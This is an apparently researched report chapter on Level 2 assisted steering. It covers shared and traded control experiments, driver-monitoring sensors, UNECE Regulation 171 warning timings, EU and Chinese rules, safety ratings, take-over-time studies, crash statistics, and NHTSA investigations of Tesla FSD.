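Experiments can show what drivers do as well as what they say. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel that could apply torque. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-lane country road with oncoming traffic, and repeatedly pulled out to overtake slower vehicles. Once in every automated drive, it steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as though its sensors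 had missed the rider, and the driver had to steer away to prevent a collision.

Each person drove four times with shared control and four times with traded control. With traded control, the system disengaged when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, which is about 1 newton at the rim of a 40 cm wheel. It gradually re-engaged once the driver's torque had stayed below that level for a second.

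Drivers reacted sooner under shared control, by 1.33 standard deviations, a large difference. Their strongest push on the wheel was 0.57 standard deviations weaker. Their shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist was 0.35 standard deviations longer, so they stayed further from a collision.

The reaction time result needs some caution because the researchers measured it differently in the two versions. Under shared control, a reaction began when the driver's torque opposed the system's, whereas under traded control it began when that torque made the system disengage. Time to collision doesn't have this problem, and on that measure the advantage of shared control was much smaller, though still statistically significant.

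The average conflict between the driver's torque and the system's was about the same under shared control as under traded control. The greater the conflict, the less drivers felt that the car understood their intentions. Some complained that shared control forced them into movements they did not want, while others found it hard to readjust after the abrupt handovers of traded control. Drivers who reacted later reported feeling more in control, so a driver's sense of control is a poor guide to how quickly they will catch a fault.

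The drivers were 23 to 36 years old and came from a university. They could not brake, and the researchers had warned them that the system might cause a collision. A driver who has used a reliable system for a year would probably be less alert. George and colleagues also left out the warnings that a real traded system might give, and they present the study mainly as a test of their method.

De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, describe an older experiment that found a starker difference. Flemisch and colleagues simulated a sensor failure just before a bend. Everyone using shared control stayed in the lane, and everyone who had left the steering to the automation ran off the road. De Winter objects that such a failure is very unlikely to happen at the worst possible moment, when the driver is also unaware of the system's limits. That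 is a fair point about frequency, but the reason for having a driver is to handle rare failures.

### Conflict, speed and after-effects

Shared control has drawbacks even when nothing fails. The system's planned path may differ from the driver's, and automatic lane changes make this more likely. If the system starts to overtake a lorry while the driver intends to stay behind it, they steer against each other. Maggi, in a thesis at the University of Leeds, found that helping drivers to steer can produce conflict when they have chosen to take over, but is very useful when the system has handed over to a driver who was barely engaged.

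Drivers may also offset the safety benefit by going faster. In *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, drivers kept to their lane better with continuous guidance than without it, but drove about 7 km/h faster on average. They did not speed up significantly when the guidance came on only if the car strayed too far from the lane's center.

When the assistance stops, drivers can also steer worse than if they had never had it. In one simulator experiment that de Winter and colleagues cite, drivers averaged 0.14 to 0.16 metres from the middle of the lane with continuous guidance, compared with 0.23 metres without it. The experimenters then switched the guidance off without warning just before a bend. After driving with the stronger guidance, people strayed as far as 0.68 metres on average, compared with 0.46 metres when they had steered by hand throughout, because they had become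 used to a torque that was no longer there. The effect soon passed, and even at the closest point drivers were on average 3.7 seconds from crossing the lane line. However, the drives lasted only seven minutes, and longer ones might make people more dependent on the guidance.

### When the driver should not have the last word

The evidence so far concerns drivers correcting a machine, but in an emergency the driver may be the one who makes the mistake. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this in a simulator in 2020 with a system that steered around a pedestrian. The traded-control version disconnected the steering wheel so the driver could not interfere.

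De Winter used their results to estimate how many collisions there would be in 1,000 emergencies if the system steered correctly in 99% of them and into oncoming traffic in the rest. The estimate was 10 collisions with the wheel disconnected, 55 with strong shared control and 228 with weak shared control, so there were fewer collisions when the driver had less influence over the steering. This is direct evidence against always leaving the final action to a person, although the 99% is an assumption and the emergencies were simulated. Abbink, who favours shared control, replies that emergency systems do something people cannot do well, and that the real question is how to steer during the rest of the journey.

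For ordinary driving, a test-track experiment gives Abbink's view some support. A car steered itself uncomfortably close to a parked car, with the same control software set up for either shared or traded control. Drivers with traded control took over completely. Those with shared control had to push against the system to correct the path, but it stayed on, and they preferred this version.

Manufacturers are working on systems that make such corrections easier. The steering manufacturer JTEKT describes one in *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving*. When the driver turns the wheel, the software adjusts both the wheel's resistance and the car's planned path, in effect changing *K* and *g* together. JTEKT reports that several drivers steered a real car smoothly and with less effort, but it was testing its own system.

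Petermeijer, who moderates between the other two, suggests traded control for simple roads where the system can give plenty of warning, and shared control where the system's limits are hard to predict. This is a hypothesis, and few experiments have compared the two designs directly. One of the main arguments for shared control is that it keeps drivers engaged. Petermeijer doubts this, because after long use drivers may keep their hands on the wheel while their attention wanders.

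## How the car checks that the driver can still act

Petermeijer's doubt applies to any Level 2 system. Regulation 171 bars a car from starting a manoeuvre when it detects that the driver has disengaged, and requires it to stop if the driver remains disengaged. Both rules depend on sensors that monitor the driver's hands, head and eyes. These sensors can miss an inattentive driver or needlessly warn an attentive one.

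### Hands on the wheel

Electric power steering already measures how hard the driver turns the wheel, so manufacturers first used that measurement to detect hands. A hand resting on one side of the rim pulls the wheel slightly, and the software treats this torque as a sign that the driver is holding on. But a driver who holds the wheel evenly with both hands on a straight road may produce almost no torque, and the car then displays a hands-off warning by mistake. Drivers learn to tug the wheel when the warning appears, which shows only that a hand was there for a moment.

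A weight can produce the same torque. Hanging 200 grams from one side of a wheel 40 cm across applies a force of about 2 newtons at 20 cm from the centre, a torque of about 0.4 newton metres. That is twice the torque at which the traded-control system in George's simulator gave up the steering.

In 2018 the American road safety agency, NHTSA, ordered the seller of one such weight, the Autopilot Buddy, to stop selling it. Three years later the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports hung a weighted chain on the wheel of a Tesla Model Y, and the car drove around a closed track with nobody in the driver's seat. Software can make this trick harder by detecting torque that hardly varies, since a person's grip changes constantly.

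A touch-sensitive wheel avoids the problem by detecting contact instead of force, using a conductive layer beneath the leather. The human body conducts electricity, so a hand on the rim changes the layer's capacitance (its capacity to store charge), even if the driver isn't turning the wheel. A plastic-coated weight changes it much less. If the layer has separate zones, the car can also distinguish one hand from two. Thick gloves weaken the signal, and an owner may still find an object that imitates a hand. Even a correct reading doesn't prove that the driver is watching the road, because they can keep one hand on the wheel and hold a phone in the other.

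UNECE treats drivers as *motorically disengaged* when they have taken their hands off the steering control. The definition does not mention torque, and UNECE leaves manufacturers to choose a sensor and demonstrate it to the approval authority. According to the Spanish text in BOE, the 01 series of amendments requires manufacturers to design the system so that drivers cannot satisfy a request by tapping the wheel and letting go.

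### Eyes on the road

Cameras have largely replaced torque sensing as the main safeguard. General Motors put a camera on the steering column for its hands-off system, Super Cruise, in 2017. Tesla began using the camera above its mirror to monitor drivers in May 2021, a month after the Consumer Reports test.

Most of these cameras work in near-infrared light, which lets the car illuminate a driver's face at night without dazzling them. Software locates the face and estimates which way the head is pointing. It then finds the pupils and the reflections of the infrared lamps on the eyes, and calculates the direction of gaze from their positions. It compares that direction with a map of the cabin to work out whether the driver is looking at the road, a mirror or something else.

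Head direction is a poor substitute for gaze direction, because a driver can read a phone just below the wheel while barely moving their head. According to a review for the European Commission, measures like head direction give only a rough estimate of gaze and can be wrong. The review suggests relying mainly on eye movements and using these rougher measures when the camera cannot see the eyes.

UNECE likewise requires the car to track at least the driver's gaze. The car may use head posture when it cannot determine the gaze, for example because the driver's sunglasses block infrared light, or when head posture reveals inattention sooner. If the car temporarily cannot tell where the driver is looking, it may keep assisting but must not leave its lane.

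Drivers count as *visually disengaged* when they look away from every area that matters for driving at that moment. The manufacturer lists these areas, and under the original text it cannot include the dashboard, so a driver who looks at the instruments for too long gets the same warning as one reading a message.

### From the first warning to an automatic stop

In paragraph 5.5.4.2, UNECE sets out three kinds of warning and an automatic response.

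- A *hands-on request* is a visual signal, and it ends when the driver puts a hand back on the wheel.
- An *eyes-on request* adds a sound or a vibration to the visual signal, unless the car can be sure that the driver has seen it. It ends when the driver looks back at the road or another relevant area.
- A *direct control alert* tells the driver to take over the steering, or both steering and speed, immediately. Looking up is no longer enough, and the driver has to drive without the assistance.
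- A *driver unavailability response* brings the car to a stop if the driver still hasn't reacted.

Manufacturers may skip a stage, start at a later one or give several warnings at once, so the times UNECE gives are upper limits.

Suppose a driver travelling on a motorway at 130 km/h, or 36 metres per second, looks down at a phone and doesn't look up again. The table shows the latest point at which each stage may begin under the original text, and under the 01 series when the driver is using its hands-off mode.

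| Stage | Original text | 01 series, hands-off mode |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes-on request | 5 seconds, 180 metres | 3.5 seconds, 130 metres |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 seconds, 290 metres | 6.5 seconds, 230 metres |
| Direct control alert | 13 seconds, 470 metres | 11.5 seconds, 420 metres |
| Driver unavailability response | 18 seconds, 650 metres | 16.5 seconds, 600 metres |

The last row shows where the automatic response starts. If the car then braked at 3 m/s², it would need another 12 seconds and about 220 metres to stop. Under the original text, a car whose driver lost consciousness could therefore keep moving for over half a minute and cover almost 900 metres before stopping.

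The car continues to steer and keep its distance during that time, so the long delay is dangerous mainly if the assistance also fails. The warning sequence limits how long a car can go on without anyone supervising it, but it does little to protect against a sudden fault. A steering fault can move a car 0.8 metres sideways in one second, as calculated in the previous section, long before the first eyes-on request is due.

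Even for that purpose, the first warning comes late. According to the Commission's review, research by Klauer and colleagues suggests that crash risk rises significantly once a driver looks away from the road for more than two seconds. Under the original text, a car at 130 km/h can travel another 108 metres after those two seconds before it warns the driver. The drivers in Klauer's research were steering for themselves, so two seconds may be too strict for a car that holds its own lane. A two-second limit would also trigger a warning whenever the driver looked a little too long at the navigation screen, and people tend to ignore warnings that are usually needless.

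UNECE allows far more time when the driver's only lapse is taking their hands off the wheel. The car must first ask the driver to hold the wheel after five seconds, or after ten if it can confirm that the driver is looking at the road. It may wait another ten seconds before adding a sound or vibration, and ten more before it begins to stop. A driver who watches the road without holding the wheel could therefore travel for 30 seconds, or more than a kilometre at 130 km/h, before the car begins to stop.

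The eye limits alone do not stop a driver from looking away most of the time. Under the original text, a look at the road can count as renewed attention if it lasts at least 0.2 seconds. A driver who repeatedly read a phone for 4.9 seconds and looked up for 0.2 seconds would watch the road only 4% of the time without ever reaching the five-second limit. UNECE requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short looks away, for instance by requiring a longer look at the road, but the original text gives no figures for this.

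### What later amendments changed

The 01 series left the time limits unchanged for drivers who must keep their hands on the wheel. In hands-off mode, the limit for the first eyes-on request falls gradually from 5 seconds at 60 km/h to about 4.4 seconds at 90 km/h and 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h. The later stages follow at the same intervals as before.

That saves only 1.5 seconds, or 54 metres at full motorway speed, although the driver now also has to put their hands back on the wheel. When the car can predict that the driver will need to hold the wheel, for example because the motorway is ending, it must prompt them at least five seconds in advance. If it doesn't detect this in time, it must issue a direct control alert unless it can keep steering once the driver is holding the wheel again.

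The 01 series is also stricter about short glances. If the driver looks up after an eyes-on request but looks away again for at least a second within the next two seconds, the car must repeat the request immediately. This applies only after a first request, so a driver who always looks up after 4.9 seconds is still covered only by the manufacturer's own safeguards.

The penalty for ignoring warnings changed more than the timing did. The original text requires a manufacturer to disable the system until the next start only when a driver has triggered more than one automatic stop, while the 01 series requires this after one. The system also locks the driver out no later than the second direct control alert for prolonged inattention, or the third strengthened request within 30 minutes of driving. The lock-out lasts at least 30 minutes with the car switched on, and by the end of the trip the car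 must prompt the driver to read its information on the system.

UNECE's working party submitted further changes to both versions for a vote in November 2026. GlobalAutoRegs's list of amended paragraphs for the original text does not include the warning times, so the original warning sequence would not change. The proposal for the 01 series would set a three-second limit on looking at the dashboard. Any changes approved in November could not take effect before May 2027.

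### The distraction warning in every new European car

Since 7 July 2026, every new car in the EU, whether or not it can steer itself, has needed a system that detects driver distraction. Service Public, the French government's information site, describes a camera behind the steering wheel and an alert that sounds after more than six seconds of inattention between 20 and 50 km/h, or more than 3.5 seconds from 50 km/h. Shu (2026) points out in *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* that the rule has made direct driver monitoring standard in one of the world's largest car markets.

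Under the two limits, a driver looking away at just under 50 km/h can cover 83 metres before the alert, but only 49 metres at 50 km/h. At 130 km/h the distance is 126 metres, compared with 180 metres for the first eyes-on request under the original Regulation 171. So the EU gives people who steer for themselves less time to look away than UNECE gives people using assistance. This makes sense if the assistance keeps the car safely in its lane in the meantime, but less sense if the main danger is that assisted drivers get into the habit of looking away.

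The distraction warning is much weaker in another respect, because a driver can ignore it and the car doesn't have to slow down or stop. Drivers can also turn the system off, although it comes back on at the next start. A DCAS, by contrast, cannot be active unless it can monitor the driver.

Other countries may adopt the same approach. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025), the UN's vehicle forum has adopted a new Regulation 183, based on the EU's rule. In *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars*, Popa (2026) calls Europe's cameras and American plans to stop requiring a steering wheel opposite bets on safety. The comparison is a little unfair, since the American plan concerns cars that have no driver to monitor.

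### China's mandatory standard

China is introducing rules for assisted driving, which is already common there. Science and Technology Daily's *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released* (2026) reports that 70% of new passenger cars in 2026 have combined steering and speed assistance, and that more than 30% can also follow a navigation route.

The mandatory standard, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* (2026), it divides the systems into three tiers: basic single-lane, basic multi-lane and navigation-assisted. Each tier has its own requirements, and manufacturers must pass track tests, road trials and a document review. The standard also covers data recording, user manuals and training, which matter when investigators have to establish what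 a driver knew and did.

The authorities made driver monitoring central to the standard. Gasgoo's *Draft for approval of mandatory national standard for safety requirements* describes the version that the industry ministry completed in April 2026. While the system is active, the car must continuously check whether the driver's hands are off the wheel or their eyes are off the road. Its warnings become stronger in stages, each with a time limit. The draft also includes rules for reducing risk when the driver doesn't respond and for choosing a place to stop. It applies to both passenger and goods vehicles, according to Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026).

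The 2025 draft proposed a lock-out much like UNECE's. According to China Daily's *China proposes national safety standards for level-2 driver assistance systems*, a driver would be unable to use the system for at least 30 minutes after an automatic intervention, or after repeatedly letting go of the wheel or looking away.

Li (2026), in *China mandates safety rules for driver-assist systems as adoption hits 70%*, reports that the final requirements are stricter than the international ones. Separate requirements for each tier are a clearer difference than a 30-minute lock-out, which is also the minimum in the 01 series. The tiers matter because a car that follows a route through junctions and roundabouts can fail in many more ways than one that stays in its lane.

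### What the ratings reward

Regulators set a minimum, while consumer ratings give manufacturers a reason to go beyond it. IIHS published its first ratings of safeguards in partial automation in March 2024, covering 14 systems. It rated 11 poor, two marginal and one, Lexus's Teammate with Advanced Drive, acceptable. None earned the top rating of good.

To earn a good rating from IIHS, a system must monitor both the driver's gaze and their hands. Within 10 seconds of detecting inattention, it must begin an alert of at least two kinds, such as a sound and a visual signal. Within 20 seconds, it must add a third kind or begin to slow the car. UNECE's original text requires a quicker response when the driver looks away but can allow a slower one when their hands are off the wheel. IIHS also expects the driver to start or confirm every automatic lane change, so one that the system starts without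 confirmation would count against a car even if it is legal under the 01 series.

These ratings describe the systems as they were in early 2024, and carmakers can change warnings through software updates. The ratings assess the design of the safeguards and do not measure how many crashes the safeguards prevent.

Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing organisation, assesses driving assistance and its safeguards together. Its *Protocol Assisted Driving* (current version July 2026) covers driver monitoring and how the car works with a driver who intervenes. It also covers how well the car controls its speed and steering, and how it handles a system failure, an impaired or unresponsive driver, or an imminent collision.

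A result from the first round of ratings, in 2020, shows why these subjects are combined. A Tesla Model 3 scored 87 points for the quality of its assistance but 36 for keeping the driver engaged, and only the lower of the two scores counted towards the total. With 95 points for its safety backup, the car received 131 points and a rating of "moderate", behind cars with less capable steering. Tesla still relied on steering torque at the time.

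Euro NCAP also tests driver cameras separately. Under its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), testers record when a driver's gaze first lands on a given spot, when it returns to the road and when the eyes close. They compare these times with when a warning is due, and allow a limited number of late responses.

Euro NCAP's 2023 rules count a driver as distracted after a single look away of three seconds, or after several shorter looks away that add up to 10 seconds within any 30. The phone reader from the earlier example, who keeps looking up for a fifth of a second, would reach that total in little more than 10 seconds.

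### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

ETSC objects that looking at the road is not the same as paying attention to it. A more accurate camera would not solve this problem, and a car can only check for indirect signs of attention.

One such sign is a fixed gaze, because people who are deep in thought tend to move their eyes less and look straight ahead. The 01 series therefore requires an eyes-on request in hands-off mode if the driver's gaze has not moved for a significant time, which the manufacturer defines. The changes sent to the November vote would extend checks on how the direction of gaze varies. These checks may catch a driver who is drifting off with their eyes open. But they could also flag an attentive driver who has little reason to look around on an empty road at night, and miss a daydreamer who glances at the mirrors out of habit.

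The way a person drives is also not much help in judging their attention. In *Detecting and Quantifying Mind Wandering during Simulated Driving*, Baldwin, Roberts and colleagues (2017) had people drive a monotonous motorway for 20 minutes, twice a day on five days. When a tone sounded from time to time, the drivers reported whether their minds were on the driving, and often they were not. Drivers varied their lane position less when their minds wandered than when they were concentrating, so a car that used steady steering as a sign of attention would have rated them as more attentive when they were less so. The problem is worse in a Level 2 car, because the car steers and there may be no steering by the driver to assess.

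Baldwin's team did find differences in the brain's electrical activity. When drivers' minds wandered, alpha waves were stronger and the brain responded less to the tone. This suggests that mind wandering can be measured in principle, but the measurement requires electrodes, which few drivers will wear.

Eye tracking needs no contact with the driver and gives some information about their attention. Bixler and D'Mello (2016), in *Automatic gaze-based user-independent detection of mind wandering during computerized reading*, trained software to predict when readers would say that their minds had wandered. It was right 72% of the time when they asked readers at the end of a page (60% by chance) and 67% of the time when they interrupted them mid-page (59% by chance). Mind wandering is easier to detect in reading than in driving, because a reader's eyes should follow the lines of text, whereas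 there is no single correct way to look at a road.

A detector with roughly this accuracy would be a nuisance in a car. Suppose it checked once a minute, caught 70% of the moments when the driver's mind was wandering and wrongly flagged 30% of the others. A driver whose mind wandered for 20 minutes in an hour would get 14 correct warnings and 12 false ones. An attentive driver also has no obvious way to show that a warning is false, since they are already looking at the road.

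Such a detector could still be useful if the car acted on it without bothering the driver. Euro NCAP's testers already record when emergency braking or a collision warning starts, both for an attentive driver and for an inattentive one. If the detector wrongly guesses that a driver is daydreaming, giving a collision warning half a second earlier does little harm, but a direct control alert based on the same guess could take the assistance away from a driver who was supervising it properly.

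## How well drivers supervise: experiments and crash records

A camera can show that a driver is facing the road, but not how quickly the driver could take control. Researchers measure this as *take-over time*, the time from a warning or a hazard until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to take over.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants and obtained 520 average take-over times, one for each condition tested. The mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds overall and 2.14 seconds for Level 2. At 130 km/h, a car travels 77 metres in the 2.14 seconds before the driver begins to brake or steer.

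The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it mostly reflects how long people wait when they don't need to hurry. The table shows how the average changed when experimenters varied one factor at a time.

| Comparison | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | 1.33 seconds longer |
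| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Some warning, compared with none | 0.58 seconds shorter |
| Warning by sound or vibration, compared with a visual one only | 1.41 seconds shorter |
| Second take-over, compared with the first | 1.00 second shorter |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration come from five or fewer studies each. The last row is the most relevant to ordinary driving, because an owner may drive for months before the first take-over that matters, while a volunteer in a simulator may face several in an hour.

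The standard deviation describes differences between experimental conditions, and individual drivers vary more. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that some people in these experiments took far longer than their group's average, and that the collisions come from those slow drivers. The participants also knew they were in an experiment. But the analysis left out experiments that required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, and such drivers may well react faster.

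Sekadakis and Yannis reviewed 51 studies in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* and found that shorter take-over times were associated with harsher braking and steering, more weaving within the lane and moderately more crashes. A dangerous situation can cause both a quick reaction and a crash, so this doesn't mean drivers should wait. They also found that urgent requests were associated with take-over times 37% longer, whereas the review by Zhang and colleagues found that drivers reacted faster when a collision was closer. The two reviews may have classified urgency differently.

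Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues review road experiments in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* and report that people respond faster on real roads. They also cite a finding that drivers need at least 15 seconds before they watch the road as much as in manual driving. So a driver may have a foot on the brake within two seconds but still be working out what is happening half a kilometre later.

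Warnings on the road sometimes leave much less time than that. In 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui province, killing three people. According to the South China Morning Post, Xiaomi said that the car had been travelling at 116 km/h with driver assistance on, and that two seconds before the impact it told the driver to take over. At that speed the car travels 64 metres in two seconds, and needs 65 metres to stop under hard braking (8 m/s²). Even a driver who reacted instantly would therefore have hit the barrier, though at very low speed, and a driver with the average Level 2 take-over time would not have started braking before the impact.

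### What drivers do after weeks with the system

In take-over experiments, the experimenter chooses what the driver is doing beforehand, such as reading or watching the road, so these experiments don't measure how often real drivers do those things.

Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants, 19 of them on real roads and 22 in simulators. With Level 2 on, drivers were more likely to look away from the road and to do something other than driving, but their mental workload did not change significantly. One explanation is that drivers spend the effort the car saves them on other activities rather than on looking for hazards. Those activities included using the radio and talking to a passenger as well as texting, so not all of them are dangerous.

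Detecting whether a habit is forming requires observing more than one drive. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, followed three groups of volunteers for four weeks and compared their driving with and without Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system. They measured visual-manual disengagement, which includes handling a phone and taking both hands off the wheel. In two groups, drivers using the system were more likely to be disengaged in the second part of the trial than in the first. Drivers in the third group took their hands off the wheel and were distracted at a high rate in both parts.

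This difference between groups suggests that complacency does not always grow slowly, as is usually assumed. Some drivers learn to trust the system over several weeks, while others seem to trust it from the start. A safeguard that tightens only after months of use would come too late for the second group.

The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* reports a longer trial, in which people drove with Level 2 systems for six to eight weeks. They had the system on more than 70% of the time. As they gained experience, the car warned them more often and they took up more secondary tasks.

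Drivers in these field trials chose when to use the system, a weakness that simulator studies avoid. In the AAA Foundation's trial, drivers were less likely to use it when the driving was demanding, so the hours with the system on were also the easier hours. People look away more on an empty motorway whether or not the system is steering. Reagan and colleagues removed part of this problem by comparing the same driver's early and late weeks with the system on, although a driver may also start to use the system on different roads.

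### Do cars with Level 2 crash less?

Drivers who look away more do not necessarily crash more, because the car may prevent more collisions than their inattention causes. The best evidence on this comes from IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which analyses insurance claims.

Later research did not support the conclusion of HLDI (2019) that Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, was preventing crashes. HLDI had wanted more research into how the system did this. In Hagerty's *Research Offers Little Evidence That Partial Automation Prevents Crashes*, Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 with automatic emergency braking and a collision warning had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than those without them. Neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT Assist brought any further reduction.

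According to IIHS, property damage claims for BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017 were 13% lower with collision warning and emergency braking, and 25% lower in cars that also had adaptive cruise control. Adding BMW's Level 2 system, Driving Assistant Plus, made no further significant difference. These results suggest that keeping a distance from the car in front may help, but they show no sign that automatic steering adds to the benefit.

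HLDI's data come from insurers covering 85% of private vehicles in the United States, but a claim does not record whether the system was on or what kind of road the car was on. A scrape in a car park counts the same as a motorway collision. If motorway crashes made up a tenth of all claims and Level 2 prevented a fifth of those crashes, total claims would fall by only 2%, which would be easy to miss.

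Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore used police reports, which do identify the road. *Convenience or safety system?* (2024) compares rear-end and lane-departure crashes per mile on motorways and similar roads for the Nissans and BMWs with different systems. BMWs with Driving Assistant Plus did not have significantly fewer of these crashes than BMWs with lane departure prevention alone. Nissans with ProPILOT Assist had fewer than Nissans with only lane departure prevention or emergency braking.

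Cicchino then ran the same comparison on roads with limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) or less, where drivers would rarely have the system on. The Nissans with ProPILOT Assist crashed less there too, so something else about those cars or their owners probably explains at least part of the difference. The owners who paid for the system may be more careful, or the cars may be newer, with better headlights and less worn tyres. Cicchino concluded that there was no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes in the real world.

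This does not show that the systems have no benefit. They may have a real benefit on motorways, but owners may also differ, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. The cars are also old by the standards of 2026, and most could do little more than stay in lane and keep their distance. The results are weaker evidence about a system that handles junctions, which could prevent more kinds of crash but also cause more.

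### Tesla's crash figures

Tesla has published much more favourable numbers. Its safety report for the third quarter of 2025 listed one crash per 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot, its older assistance system. Teslas driven without it had one crash per 993,000 miles, and the average for all American cars was one per 702,000. Taken at face value, these figures mean that drivers went more than six times as far between crashes with Autopilot as without it.

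Road type alone can produce a large part of such a gap. Suppose that motorways have one crash per million miles, other roads have four, and the assistance has no effect. If 90% of assisted miles are on motorways, assisted driving has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 crashes per million miles. If 30% of manual miles are on motorways, manual driving has 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1. Assisted driving would seem 2.4 times as safe because drivers use the system mostly on motorways.

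These invented numbers explain only part of Tesla's gap, and some of the rest may be a real benefit. But drivers also choose when to use assistance on a given road, and they tend to switch it off when conditions get difficult. The comparison with the national average is also flawed because Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or other restraint deployed, while the national figure includes many milder ones, and because American cars are older on average than Teslas. In Tesla's own figures, its cars went 41% further between crashes than the average car even without Autopilot, so part of the gap doesn't come from automatic steering.

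Tesla has since offered regulators broader evidence in *Article 39*, a collection of safety evidence for the European approval of FSD (Supervised). It compares collision rates under different kinds of control in North America and examines lane changes separately. It also covers driving by Tesla's own engineers in European conditions and tests on fixed routes in six large European cities. Tesla argues that the evidence as a whole shows that driving with the system is at least as safe as driving without it.

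The fixed routes are a sensible answer to the objection about road type, since both kinds of driving can cover the same streets, but they leave open the objection, raised over the Dutch approval, that company testers are not ordinary owners. These figures also all describe a car and a supervising driver together, so a low crash rate could mean that the software is very good or that drivers correct it very often.

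### Two American investigations

NHTSA is examining cases in which the combination of driver and system failed. Its Office of Defects Investigation normally begins with a *preliminary evaluation* and may upgrade it to an *engineering analysis*, which is more detailed and can lead to a recall. The central question in two of its investigations, both into FSD, is whether drivers had a fair chance to step in.

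NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), on 7 October 2025, covering an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. The agency cited 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed nobody. In most of the incidents, the car either drove through a red light or entered a lane meant for oncoming traffic. NHTSA accepts that the driver is responsible for obeying traffic law at all times, but it is concerned that some of FSD's movements may "forestall the driver's supervision" because they come without warning.

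Six of the crashes involved a red light. In at least some cases the car had stopped correctly and then moved off while the light was still red. Several incidents occurred at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. A driver who has just watched the car stop has little reason to keep a foot over the brake. If the car pulls away at 2 m/s² and the driver takes 2.14 seconds to start braking, it travels nearly 6 metres before it stops again, which at many junctions puts the front of the car in the path of crossing traffic.

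Two months later the count of complaints had risen from 44 to 62. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated 3 December, asks the company to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened in each crash, and how long before each violation the car issued any alert. In December 2026, 14 months after it began, the investigation appears to be still open as a preliminary evaluation.

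FSD relies on cameras alone, and Tesla added software that is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs them and warn the driver. NHTSA began investigating FSD's performance in poor visibility in October 2024 and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. By then it had identified nine crashes, including one that killed a person and another that injured someone. The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

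In the crashes reviewed in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla's system did not detect ordinary conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the impact. Tesla told NHTSA that an update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also described gaps in its data that kept it from identifying such crashes consistently. NHTSA believes these gaps may have led to under-reporting, so there may have been more than nine.

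The warning matters so much because the driver may not notice that a camera's view is obscured. A low sun that blinds a camera may only make a driver squint. The road still looks passable and the car seems to be driving normally, so the driver has no reason to take over. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, also says that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that it was up to them to avoid the hazard. NHTSA asked Tesla how much time passes between the first sign of an obscured view, the system's recognition of it, the alert and the moment the system switches off.

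The engineering analysis was open when NHTSA sent that letter and still seems to be open. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described it as a current investigation after a crash in October 2026. Neither case has produced a finding that FSD is defective.

### The Changan crash, second by second

Few public records are detailed enough to show when a driver could still have prevented a crash. One of the better ones covers a Changan Qiyuan A07 that hit the back of a lorry on the Jiguang Expressway in Jiangxi, China, at about four in the morning on 2 October 2025, killing three people.

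Internet Info Agency's *Changan Qiyuan A07 Crash Kills Three* (2026) gives the times from the official investigation but not the car's speed, so the distances in the table assume 120 km/h, the highest speed limit on Chinese expressways.

| Time | What the driver did | Distance to the lorry at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 3:59:34 | Switched on the assistance system | 1,330 metres |
| 4:00:00 | Took both hands off the wheel | 470 metres |
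| 4:00:09 | Pressed neither pedal from here on | 170 metres |
| 4:00:14 | Hit the lorry | 0 metres |

The sequence lasted 40 seconds. The driver let go of the wheel within half a minute of switching the system on, which looks more like habit than attention fading over a long drive.

The lorry was parked illegally in the fast lane, on a stretch without street lights. According to News18a, neither the driver nor the system braked effectively. Changan said the system, an older version without lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), may fail to detect obstacles in the dark. The investigators named the driver's distraction and the illegal parking as the direct causes.

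At 120 km/h, a driver with the average Level 2 take-over time travels 71 metres before braking and another 69 metres while braking hard, for a total of 140 metres. On a lit road, or with the lorry's own lights visible from a distance, the driver had to notice the lorry by about 4:00:10, ten seconds after letting go of the wheel, to stop short of it.

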